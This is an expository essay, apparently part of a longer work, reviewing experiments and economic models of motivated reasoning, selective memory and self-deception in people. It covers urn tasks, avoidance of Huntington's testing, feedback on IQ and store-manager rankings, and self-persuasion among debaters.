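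Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, gave 222 people in London and Berlin a problem with an exact answer. A computer picked one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew the initial odds and saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn. After each draw, they estimated the chance that it was the mostly blue urn. Two groups would receive £10 if the urn was mostly blue and £0.10 if it was mostly red, so blue balls were good news for them. A third group would receive the same small payment either way.

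Barron estimated how strongly people responded to each kind of ball, on a scale where 1 is the Bayesian response. After a correction for participants who hedged, one group with money at stake scored 1.02 for good news and 1.12 for bad, and the other scored 1.14 and 1.11. Neither difference was statistically significant, and he found no sizeable subgroup who favoured good news. His task had neither of the features associated with wishful thinking in the Amsterdam team's work, because the outcome was a gain and the evidence came with exact probabilities.

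The null result in Thaler (2024), *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, is more surprising because the evidence participants received left a lot of room for interpretation. More than 1,500 Americans answered questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each gave a guess that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true figure was above or below their guess, from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and estimated the chance that the source was truthful. Since they considered both messages equally likely, a Bayesian would trust them equally. Motivated reasoning would lead someone who wanted to believe that more children survive to put more trust in "above".

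Participants gave good news a 57.5% chance of coming from the truthful source and bad news 57.8%. The same method did detect bias on other subjects. People rated news 5.3 points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it said they had done better on the quiz than they thought. Thaler could rule out an effect of good news even a third as large as these. Most people he surveyed expected such news to make people happier but not to bias their judgement.

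Thaler suggests that people distort beliefs that serve a purpose, such as protecting their self-image or helping them persuade others, and that the pleasure of a belief is not enough. This explanation is incomplete, because participants in the Amsterdam laboratory had nobody to persuade about the tilt of a patch, and their self-image did not depend on it. A simpler explanation is that good news about strangers' survival rates pleases most people only mildly, while a shock due in eight seconds frightens them. In terms of the trade-off formula, the comfort in Thaler's questions may have been too small to produce a bias. In his surveys, he asked whether good news would make people happier or less happy, but not by how much.

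### When two explanations compete

Hope of a gain can still bend belief in some people. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, used money to make 193 students prefer one answer to another. Because the question concerned only coloured balls in urns, their self-image was not involved. Each problem offered two possible explanations of the same evidence. In one problem, a computer chose urn X or urn Y with equal probability, from either cart A or cart B:

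| Share of purple balls | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

Suppose the ball drawn is purple. The chance that it came from an urn marked X is 74% if it came from cart A and 29% if it came from cart B. A Bayesian gives weight to both carts and arrives at 49%. Someone who settles on a single explanation should pick cart B, because it makes a purple ball more likely, and say 29%. A wish for X might lead her to pick cart A instead and say 74%.

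Students answered the same problems in two blocks. In one block, an X urn paid about 13 cents more than a Y urn, which raised the stated chance of X by 1.7 points on average. Qiao used the other block to classify the students. The rise was 0.5 points among the 60% or more who weighed both explanations, and 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who relied on the one that fitted best. That smaller group contained only about 33 people, but the difference remained when Qiao classified the students in other ways.

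The auditor's report also has two possible explanations. The trial may have failed because the system is flawed or because it was held in the busiest month. Hope may move the manager's estimate only slightly if she gives some weight to each explanation, but if she tends to pick one and reason from there, hope may determine which one she picks.

### People who decline a Huntington's test

People in all these experiments had to see the evidence, but outside the laboratory they can often avoid it. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease can choose not to take a blood test, available since 1993, that shows with certainty whether they carry the gene. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. The disease is incurable and destroys the nervous system, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50, and leads to death about 20 years later.

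Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when the study began in 1999. Over ten years about 7% took the test, and only about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300. Asked why they had not been tested, 20% of participants cited the financial cost as an important reason and 8% cited the time it took, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

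The participants also estimated their own risk. At each visit an examiner looked for symptoms but did not tell them the result. People with few symptoms put their risk at about 40%, not far below the true 50%. As symptoms developed and the true risk approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Among people whose symptoms made the examiners at least 99% sure they had the disease, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

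Untested people also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who knew that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew that they did not. They were also more likely to divorce, become pregnant or make major financial changes. Untested people behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were free of the gene, although a person with a 50% risk might be expected to fall between the two groups. Even among people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90%, only retirement showed some sign of a difference.

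Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of the optimal expectations model. Suppose being healthy is worth 1 to a person, and that if she doesn't take the test she can look forward to a healthy life whatever her real risk, p. Taking the test brings a chance p of losing that pleasure, which is worth δ. It also brings a chance p of avoiding the loss Ω that comes from planning for health and then falling ill. If the test itself costs C, its value to her is:

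p × (Ω − δ) − C

With a 50% risk, Ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the test is worth only 0.05 before subtracting any trouble or expense, so a little of either is enough to put her off. If she got no pleasure from anticipation, it would be worth 0.25. The value rises with p until the risk is so high that she would stop planning for health, and people in the study were indeed more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse. If δ is larger than Ω, she never takes it.

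Brunnermeier and Parker's original model could not explain why someone would refuse the test. This version can, because the person deciding whether to take it weighs both her true risk and the comfort of the false belief she would come to hold without it. But that also makes it harder to avoid the divided self that Caplin and Leahy objected to.

Someone can refuse the test without deceiving herself. She may correctly believe that her risk is 50% and decline for the same reason that the manager might leave the envelope shut. The evidence for self-deception is the gap between people's estimates of their risk and their symptoms, which could have other causes. People who recognise their symptoms are more likely to get tested, so over time the untested group includes a growing share of people who have not recognised theirs. Oster and colleagues allow for missed symptoms in their risk figures,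 but they base the allowance on people who know that they carry the gene and may watch themselves more closely. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the study did not vary how much people wanted to be healthy, so it cannot show that this wish caused their optimism.

The untested people's plans would also make sense for someone with an accurate view of her risk if preparing for an illness that never came were much worse than failing to prepare for one that did. At a 90% risk, it would have to be at least nine times as bad. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and they split evenly. This counts against so large an imbalance, but the question did not measure how strongly people felt, and the respondents were not chosen for being at risk of the disease.

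Avoiding the Huntington's test may be a sign that self-deception has limits, since people who could believe whatever they liked after a positive result would have no reason to fear it. In other studies that Oster and colleagues cite, about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer. Doctors can do far more with those results than with a Huntington's result. The diseases differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that people weigh comfort against usefulness when deciding whether to look for evidence, much as the people who counted dots for a larger bonus did.

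## Self-image and the memory of failure

Thaler's participants did put extra trust in good news when it was about their own quiz scores. Such news was welcome because it reflected well on them. Economists call this benefit ego utility, the belief-based utility of thinking well of one's own ability or character. Unlike anticipatory utility, it doesn't depend on anything that will happen later. If the manager had inherited the ordering system from a predecessor, the auditor's report would still have spoiled a launch she was looking forward to. Because she chose the system herself, the report also threatens her belief that she has good judgement.

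People keep flattering views of themselves through decades of feedback from exams, sales figures, rankings and colleagues. This is puzzling, because someone who took in all of that feedback and updated by Bayes' rule would lose most of her illusions. But people have some control over which feedback they get, how much they conclude from it, how much importance they give it and how much of it they remember.

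### Choosing the feedback

The economist Botond Kőszegi formally modeled ego utility in 2006. In his model, a person updates by Bayes' rule but still tends to become overconfident, because she decides when to stop looking for information. She tends to stop once she thinks well of herself, since another test could lower that opinion, and to keep looking while her opinion is low, since she has little to lose and may gain.

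If people stop testing themselves once they get a result they like, more of them can come to believe they have a good quality than actually have it. Suppose half of all managers have good judgement, and each can take a test of it up to three times. The test is right two-thirds of the time, and a manager stops once she thinks her judgement is more likely to be good than not. Half of the managers pass the first test, become 67% confident and stop. The others fall to 33% and try again. Four in nine of these pass, which takes them back to 50%, and half of that group pass the third test and reach 67%. Altogether, 61% of managers end up thinking that they probably have good judgement, though only 50% do.

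Each of these managers believes exactly what her results support. Their average confidence is still 50%, because the other 39% put their own chances at 33% or less. So a survey in which most people rate themselves above average doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

People can also choose feedback that is easy to misread. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022) let some participants choose the kind of feedback they got about their rank on an IQ test, and let others choose feedback about a random number. Those asking about their IQ were less likely to choose the most informative kind, and many chose a kind in which bad news was less conspicuous. They also changed their beliefs less in response to this inconspicuous bad news than the random-number group did. The manager could do something similar by asking the auditor for a list of lessons learned instead of a verdict.

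### Good and bad news about oneself

People who cannot avoid clear feedback may still give it too little weight. Bénabou and Tirole cite two early experiments, one by David Eil and Justin Rao in 2011 and one by Markus Möbius and colleagues, whose paper circulated for more than a decade before its journal publication in 2022. Eil and Rao gave participants an IQ test and had other people rate their looks. Participants estimated their chance of being in each tenth of the group, were told whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen participant, and then estimated again. They responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but did not lower their estimates enough after bad news, a pattern economists call asymmetric updating. Möbius and colleagues also found this pattern in beliefs about IQ scores, and found that people responded too little to both good and bad news.

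Later experiments gave mixed results. *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior* (Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, 2021) lists four studies that found asymmetric updating and seven that did not. One of the seven, Barron's urn experiment, concerned money rather than self-image, but others asked people about their own abilities.

Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, attribute part of the confusion to the usual method, which compares how people update their beliefs about themselves with how they update their beliefs about something neutral, such as another person's score. The two questions differ in more than how much people care about the answer, since people may, for example, start with firmer opinions about themselves than about a stranger.

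Their own experiment kept the question the same and changed only how much it mattered. In Munich, 419 participants solved up to 15 visual puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests and estimated their chance of being in the top half of their session. Drobner and Goerg then gave each person one of two articles at random. One described research linking IQ to income and health, and the other described research casting doubt on IQ tests as a measure of intelligence. Each participant then received two signals about whether they were in the top or bottom half. Each signal came from a messenger picked at random from three. Participants knew that two of the messengers always told the truth and the third always lied. After each signal they estimated their chances again, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

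An article about what IQ tests measure contains no information about who did well on this one, so a Bayesian would ignore it when estimating her rank. The two groups had also given similar estimates before they read anything.

Drobner and Goerg used a method from Möbius and colleagues to measure how strongly people responded to each kind of signal. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A signal that is right two-thirds of the time should double the odds of being in the top half if it is good and halve them if it is bad. On the same scale as Barron's, with 1 as the Bayesian response, people who read that IQ tests matter scored 0.80 for good signals and 0.48 for bad ones. People who read that the tests are unreliable scored 0.64 and 0.62. For someone who starts at 50%, these scores mean:

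| | After one good signal | After one bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 67% | 33% |
| Read that IQ tests matter | 63% | 42% |
| Read that IQ tests are unreliable | 61% | 39% |

Both groups adjusted their estimates too little after both good and bad signals, but only the people who had reason to care responded unequally to the two. They were also more likely to leave their estimate unchanged, or move it in the wrong direction, after a bad signal than after a good one. The other group showed no such difference.

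This is the cleanest evidence that self-image distorts how people update, though the effect is modest. At the end, the people who had read that IQ tests matter were 4.8 percentage points more confident than the others. The gap was 8.1 points among those who got two good signals and 3.7 points among those who got two bad ones, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that people who care about a test welcome good results than that they resist bad ones.

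Drobner and Goerg also told participants that they would never learn their true rank. Drobner had found in an earlier experiment that the optimism disappeared when people expected to find out at once. That may explain some of the disagreement between studies, and it fits the earlier point that the prospect of disappointment reduces the best amount of optimism. For example, a manager whose system launches in a year can benefit from mistaken optimism for longer than a student who will see the marks in ten minutes.

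### Deciding that the test did not matter

A person can also accept a bad result and deny that it means much. At the end of the experiment, Drobner and Goerg asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how important their test performance was for success in their studies and at work. The more bad signals people had received, the less important they rated it. Among people with the same score, chance alone decided who got more bad signals, so the signals must have changed the answers.

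Doubting a test after a low ranking need not be motivated, since someone with good reason to think herself clever may doubt it honestly. But participants who received more bad signals also said they had put less effort into the test, and they presumably knew how hard they had tried before they received any signals. Drobner and Goerg take this as evidence that people were making excuses. The evidence is fairly good, although a sceptic could answer that people rate their effort partly by comparison, and that someone who learns that others did better may conclude that the others tried harder.

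The excuses came mainly from the minority who had lowered their estimates more than Bayes' rule required. People who had updated neutrally or optimistically made hardly any. Drobner and Goerg suggest that the two strategies are substitutes, since someone who has explained away the test can more easily accept the result. If so, an experiment that measures only probability estimates will classify some people as unbiased when they have protected their self-image by discounting the test. The manager could correctly estimate the ordering system's 44% chance and still decide that choosing software was never a real test of her judgement.

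### Why a habit of forgetting spoils good memories

Bad feedback that someone accepts today can still lose its influence if she later forgets it. But a person who knows that she tends to forget her failures should be suspicious if she remembers none. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) modeled how suspicious she should be.

Suppose that at some point the person either receives bad news or doesn't, and that hearing nothing bad counts as good news. The chance of good news is q. If the news was bad, she will remember it later with probability L. When she looks back and finds no bad news in her memory, there are two explanations. Either there was none, which has probability q, or there was some and she has forgotten it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − L). By Bayes' rule, she should believe that the news was good with probability:

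q ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − L)]

If good and bad news were equally likely to begin with, so that q is 0.5, the results are:

| Chance of remembering bad news (L) | Belief that the news was good, when she remembers nothing bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A person who remembers no bad news can be certain that the news was good only if she never forgets bad news. If she always forgets it, her lack of such memories is no evidence of success, because she would remember none even if she had failed. A habit of forgetting bad news therefore makes every good memory weaker evidence, including the accurate ones.

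Suppose that 100 people know they forget half of their bad news, and that 50 of them learn they have failed at something while the other 50 learn they have succeeded. Of the 50 who failed, 25 remember it. The other 25 forget, and like the 50 who succeeded, they believe there is a 67% chance that they succeeded. On average, the people who failed now give themselves a 33% chance of having succeeded, and the people who succeeded give themselves only 67%. Average confidence across all 100 people is still 50%, so forgetting has only shifted confidence from the people who succeeded to those who failed.

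Forgetting bad news does raise average confidence if people underestimate how often they forget. If the same 100 people think that they remember bad news 80% of the time, those who remember none will put the chance of good news at 83%, and average confidence will rise to 62.5%. Bénabou and Tirole say that self-deception doesn't require this naivety but is stronger with it.

They also argue that the same person could settle into either habit, because each one sustains itself. In a variant of the 100-shop example, a good report would have meant that the ordering system was sure to work, and a bad one that it was sure to fail. The report was bad. As before, the manager equips one shop per point of confidence, and equipping n shops costs $10 × n², but now each point is also worth $800 to her in self-regard.

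If she is a habitual forgetter, with L at 0, forgetting the report leaves her at 50%. She gains $40,000 of self-regard and wastes $25,000 on 50 shops, so she is better off forgetting. If she is usually honest with herself, with L at 1, she trusts her memory completely, and a single lapse would take her to 100%. She would gain $80,000 and waste $100,000, so she is better off remembering. In this example, her usual honesty gives her a reason to stay honest, because the more she trusts her memory, the further a lapse would mislead her.

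### What people remember after a week or a month

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on an IQ test and measured its effect on their beliefs soon afterwards and a month later. Bad feedback lowered people's opinion of their performance at first, but the effect faded, while the effect of good feedback lasted. People were also worse at recalling bad feedback. Those who had done poorly were more likely to say they could not recall their results, even though that answer could never earn them more than guessing would.

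Paying people more for accurate beliefs weakened the pattern. This suggests that people still had at least some of the bad results in memory and had been avoiding them, since money cannot bring back a memory that is completely lost. It also fits the view of Engelmann and colleagues that a bonus helps only when it leads people to better evidence, because a bonus can give people a reason to search their memory harder.

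Coffman and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In April 2020, 1,816 students at Arizona State University took a maths quiz and a verbal quiz online, estimated how well they had done, and returned a week later. In between, about four in five learned for each quiz whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of a comparison group, while the rest received no feedback. The table shows how far the students' beliefs moved in standard deviations, a measure of how widely those beliefs varied.

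| | Right after the feedback | A week later | A week later, compared with students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| Bad news | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

The effect of good news shrank by about a third in a week, more than the effect of bad news did. Students were also about 9 percentage points less likely to recall good news correctly than bad news. The last column differs from the middle one because the students who heard nothing became more confident, by 0.12 standard deviations. Perhaps they were forgetting how hard the questions had felt. If so, the bad news did more good than it appears from the middle column, because it also limited this growing optimism.

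The results differed between men and women, which the averages don't show. Among men, the effect of bad news shrank from 0.28 to 0.20 standard deviations over the week, the same direction Zimmermann found, but among women it did not shrink. Women were also 6 to 7 points better at recalling their feedback.

Coffman and colleagues suggest that motivated memory was weaker in their experiment because accurate beliefs could improve the students' earnings. The students knew they would take harder quizzes in the second session, and they had to choose whether to be paid for maths or verbal skills and whether to compete. The feedback was also easy to remember, with only one comparison for each quiz. Students recalled 88% of it correctly, which left little room for selective forgetting. Many of the mistakes came from students who had good news about one subject and bad news about the other, and who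 may have mixed them up. The shorter delay could matter too, although a week was long enough for a strong bias to appear in experiments on investing.

### Investors who remember their gains

In *Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2024), participants chose between two investments, watched a series of gains and losses, and reported what they had seen either immediately or a week later. After a week, those who had chosen a risky stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. For example, someone who had seen ten of each would remember about twelve gains and nine losses, and would think the stock rose 58% of the time instead of 50%.

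These memories affected later choices. A week after watching the results, participants were about 8 percentage points more optimistic about their investment than the Bayesian standard justified. When they could invest again, 54% stayed with the stock although the alternative offered a better expected return. They were also too confident that they had chosen better than other people. All these errors were larger in people with more distorted memories.

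In another version, Gödker and colleagues assigned the stock at random, and the bias disappeared. These participants saw the same kind of gains and losses, so a general preference for pleasant memories cannot explain the bias. People misremembered only when the results reflected on their own decision. This may help reconcile the results with Barron's, since his participants made no choice and reported their beliefs right after each ball, before they could forget anything.

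### Managers who misremember their rank

Studies that use students and small sums leave open whether the same thing happens when people know the feedback well and have a lot at stake. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied the store managers of a food and beverage chain. Every quarter the firm ranks its managers on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's evaluation, and sends each of them the full ranking. Their bonuses depend on the ranking, and the median bonus is about 22% of a quarter's base salary. The firm also tells managers that the ranking shows how good they are at the job and holds parties for those near the top, so their self-image is at stake too.

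In late 2015 Huffman and colleagues asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. Of these managers, 47% predicted a better result than they got and only 17% a worse one. The researchers did not treat this as proof of bias, citing Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, who showed that almost everyone in a group could reasonably bet on being in its top fifth if each had seen the right mix of private evidence.

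They therefore compared the predictions with each manager's record. For 77 managers with long enough histories, they used results from eight past quarters to work out the most likely outcome. Of these managers, 48% had predicted something better and 21% something worse. A cruder benchmark, each manager's most frequent past result, gave 43% and 25%. Private information could still explain some of the gap, so they also worked out what kind of private information would bring a Bayesian's predictions closest to the managers'. Even then, 43% were too confident and 25% not confident enough. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted correctly about 35% of the time, the same as newer ones.

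The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank from the second quarter, which they had learned about two months earlier, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the true rank. Of those who answered, 56% remembered a rank that was too good and 24% one that was too bad. On average, they placed themselves more than 30 places too high in a firm with roughly 300 stores. The very best performers remembered accurately, but managers ranked just below them began to make flattering errors. Managers with worse ranks still remembered worse ranks on average. Their memories were most accurate, and least flattering, for a score that depended on a group of stores.

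Managers with flattering memories were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. Their predictions followed the rank they remembered more closely than the rank they had achieved. Huffman and colleagues then added distorted memory to their model and sorted managers by which version of the model best matched each manager's prediction. About 40% behaved as if they believed their distorted memories, 31% as if they knew their memories were flattering and made some allowance for it, and 29% as if they remembered accurately. These shares are rough because the researchers classified each manager by a single prediction.

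Overconfidence may distort managers' memories, rather than the other way round. A manager who has honestly forgotten her rank will probably guess it from her general opinion of herself, and if that opinion is too high, she will both remember too good a rank and predict too good a result. Huffman and colleagues control for past performance, age, sex and experience, but none of these measures an inflated self-opinion. The accuracy of the top performers doesn't rule out this explanation either, since they have almost no room to err upwards and a very good result may be easier to remember. Researchers could test it by showing some managers their old ranks just before they make a prediction. The reminder should lower their predictions if forgetting keeps them overconfident, but change little if they simply think too well of themselves.

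## Overconfidence as a way to motivate oneself and persuade others

The trade-off models assume that a person would decide well without optimism, so any change it makes to her decisions is a loss. But if she tends to give up too early, or her success depends on what others think of her, an inflated belief may improve the result as well as her mood.

### A remedy for weak self-control

Suppose the manager could still rescue the ordering system by spending her evenings this month rewriting the staff instructions. Success would be worth 20 to her next year, and the tedium of the work would be a loss of 6. Her true chance of success is 0.5, so the work is worth 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4, and on Sunday she decides to start the next day. But on Monday evening the tedium is immediate and the reward is still far off, and at such moments she gives future benefits only half their weight. The expected reward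 is now worth 5 to her, less than the loss of 6, so she watches television instead.

If she believed her chance was 0.65, the reward would weigh 6.5 on Monday and she would do the work. The false belief would get her the 4 she wanted on Sunday. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole treat this as the main reason to value confidence, and their account of selective memory explains how someone might come to hold such a belief.

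In general, if the task costs c now and pays V later, and the person gives the future a weight of β when the moment comes, she plans to do it whenever her chance of success is above c/V but does it only when the chance is above c/(βV). Here the two thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. Extra confidence helps with tasks that fall between them and hurts with tasks below the lower one:

| True chance of success | Result with an accurate belief | Result if she believes 0.65 |
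|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Refuses: 0 | Does it: −2 |
| 0.5 | Refuses: 0 | Does it: +4 |
| 0.8 | Does it: +10 | Does it: +10 |

If she faced only tasks with a 0.2 or 0.5 chance of success, overconfidence would benefit her as long as the 0.2 tasks made up less than two-thirds of the total. If she had better self-control and gave the future 90% of its weight, overconfidence would never help. She would do the 0.5 task anyway, so believing her chance was 0.65 would change only whether she attempted the 0.2 task. Overconfidence therefore helps only when temptation is strong and tasks with poor odds are not too common.

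The condition is stricter if the confidence comes from forgetting bad news, because she may then distrust good news and give up on things she would do well. Bénabou and Tirole work out when forgetting all bad news is better than remembering all of it, assuming that forgetting takes no effort. For a person who gives future benefits half their weight, forgetting is better if tasks that take twice as much effort are always more than eight times as rare. For a person who gives them 90% of their weight, such tasks must be more than 2,000 times as rare. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, forgetting leaves her worse off. Someone with weak enough self-control will forget anyway, because hiding each piece of bad news seems worthwhile when it arrives.

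Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that fits both sides of this trade-off. According to a review by Leary and Downs, people with high self-esteem do better after an initial failure and are more likely to persevere, but they may also keep working at problems that have no solution.

### Reasons not to know one's own ability

Confidence can also help someone who has not deceived herself. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether she is good at writing instructions. Her chance of success is 0.8 if she is and 0.5 if she isn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her honest estimate is therefore 0.65, and at that estimate she will do the work, which is worth 7 to her on average. A colleague then offers to tell her whether she is good at it. If she learns that she is, she will do the work and gain 10 on average. If she learns that she isn't, she will put it off and gain nothing. Her average gain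 would then be 5, so the free information would leave her 2 worse off. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt doesn't apply, because it assumes that the person will then choose the best act.

She would even give up as much as 2 to stay ignorant. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain self-handicapping, where people damage their own performance so that they learn little from the result. They cite experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take an impairing drug before an intelligence test. In the model, people whose confidence is too low for them to start look for feedback instead, since it can only help them.

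Underrating one's ability can also be motivating. Suppose a student will gain 20 from passing an exam, studying costs her 6, and she gives future gains only half their value when deciding whether to study. She is gifted, so studying would raise her chance of passing from 0.55 to 0.95. That is worth 8, but she counts it as 4 and doesn't study. If she thought she was average, and that studying would raise her chance from 0.20 to 0.85, she would count the gain as 6.5 and study. Bénabou and Tirole point out that this makes it possible to test the theory. People who are trying to motivate themselves should overrate their ability where talent makes effort more worthwhile and underrate it where talent makes effort less necessary, while people who only want to feel good about themselves or impress others should overrate it in both cases.

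### Changing the rule instead of the belief

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that motivation could explain why people evolved to be overconfident. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, compares two minds facing a risk worth taking at a 35% chance of success. One acts only above 50% and deludes itself that the chance is 70%. The other acts whenever the chance is above 30% and sees the 35% accurately. Both take the risk, but the first mind's false estimate will mislead it in other decisions. Pinker's analogy is a person who always dresses too warmly. She should change her rule about when to wear a sweater, because if she reset her thermometer to read five degrees high, she would also leave her potted plants outside on a night when they will freeze.

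The manager has the same problem. To face the evenings of rewriting, she may talk herself into believing that the system has a 65% chance of working, but she will then also use that figure to decide how many shops to equip. With the earlier numbers, where the true chance was 44%, she would equip 65 shops instead of 44, and the mistake would cost the company $4,410.

One answer to Pinker is that a person can't redesign her own decision rule, so the manager will keep giving future payoffs half weight every Monday evening. But she can control herself in other ways. On Sunday she could promise a colleague a finished draft by Friday, knowing that breaking the promise would cause her embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 4. On Monday the embarrassment would weigh 2 and the work would feel like a loss of only 1, so she would do it. Her beliefs would still be accurate, so she wouldn't make such a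 promise about a hopeless task. Overconfidence is the better remedy only when promises, deadlines and similar commitments are unavailable or too burdensome.

### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

Pinker accepts a different explanation, that the false belief helps to persuade other people. The manager could pretend to be confident in front of her directors, but fidgeting or an expression that doesn't match her words might give her away. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection might therefore favour a degree of self-deception. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, arguing that someone who believes her own exaggeration shows no signs of lying and avoids the mental effort that lying takes.

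Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others makes people more confident, and whether that confidence persuades. In a Munich laboratory, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and accurate estimates could earn them money. Those told about the €15 gave an average estimate of 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. The correct average was 50%, since half of every group is in the top two.

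The 4.2-point gap was barely statistically significant, and it is not significant without one participant in the comparison group who gave an estimate of 5%. A second experiment with 400 people found a gap of 6.4 points, which makes the result more convincing.

To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so chance made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. In each interview, the contestant said one sentence, stating the probability that they were in the top two, and the employer then had a few seconds to study them. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate of the contestant's chances by about 0.32 points, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. The figure fell only to 0.29 when the researchers controlled for the probability the contestant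 had stated, so employers were apparently also responding to the contestants' manner.

These results support the hypothesis, but they imply only a small benefit. If expecting to persuade someone adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each point adds 0.32 to the employer's estimate, self-deception made a contestant about 1.3 points more convincing on a scale of 100. Each employer's four estimates also had to add up to 200%, so raising one contestant's estimate meant lowering the others' total. In some sessions employers first read a three-minute guide to spotting lies, and their estimates no longer rose with contestants' confidence. This result is hard to interpret because very few contestants in those sessions had received a wrong hint.

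Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could look for feedback on their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring flattering results.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this question at four international debating tournaments, where 473 debaters from 58 countries argued over subjects such as geoengineering and the break-up of technology companies. Organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against each motion, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. In a debate on free movement within the European Union,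 for example, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought that open borders had brought more disadvantages than advantages.

At the start of the tournament, debaters on the two sides had given the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters put the chance that a fact favoured the proposition about 7 points higher if they were arguing for the motion than if they were arguing against it. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. For comparison, the gap on facts was less than 5 points between debaters whose politics agreed with a motion and those whose politics didn't. Before the debate, debaters' side had no clear effect on how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, though a small gap appeared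 afterwards.

After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, debaters could list more of them than before, but the two sides still differed by about 5 points on the facts and 8 points in confidence. In the tournaments where the researchers asked again the next day, about 80% of the gap on facts remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no difference to beliefs about facts. It seemed to reduce the gap in confidence from about 9 points to 5, but that could be due to chance.

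Schwardmann and colleagues cannot tell whether debaters deceive themselves in order to win or whether the bias is a by-product of preparing a case. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments for one side will find more of them for that side, and she may forget to allow for her one-sided search. The debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. The by-product explanation leaves open why people don't correct for such an obvious bias. The tournament judges knew about it and predicted its size quite well.

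If the bias is strategic, it should help debaters win. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the judges, but the researchers regard this as only indicative. The support is also weaker because part of the evidence concerns what debaters already believed when the tournament began. That part suggests that agreeing with one's case helps, but it does not show that talking oneself into it works as well.

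The laboratory evidence probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect they found was about a fifth as large as the average in seven earlier experiments, perhaps because journals prefer striking results or because those experiments used especially divisive subjects. The debaters had also chosen a hobby of persuading people, so others may drift less toward the side they argue for. But the more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts and just as much in their confidence that their side would win, so practice doesn't remove the bias.

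### When nobody is watching

The persuasion hypothesis does not easily explain self-deception in private. The forum essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone playing a computer game at 10 pm who knows it is time for bed. The player has nobody to persuade, but still decides that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. Engelmann and colleagues' volunteers also had no audience when they misjudged the tilt of a striped patch that might bring a shock.

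The essay's other example is an argument in which an apology would clearly work best, yet people instinctively explain why they did nothing wrong. Here there is an audience, and self-deception makes things worse. The writer accepts that the hypothesis fits some cases, such as a person who arrives two hours late to collect a partner and would find it easier to defend the delay if they came to believe it was justified.

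The essay proposes that a short-sighted part of the mind, which looks for whatever feels good now, feeds excuses to a newer part that plans ahead. Commenters disagreed about the details, and one argued that no special explanation is needed, because a mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid unpleasant ones. This is speculation, but it also exposes a weakness in the motivation theory. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the self who plans ahead misleads the self who is tempted. The game player does the reverse, since the temptation produces the belief. The manager could do the same on Monday evening by deciding that the instructions were never the real problem.

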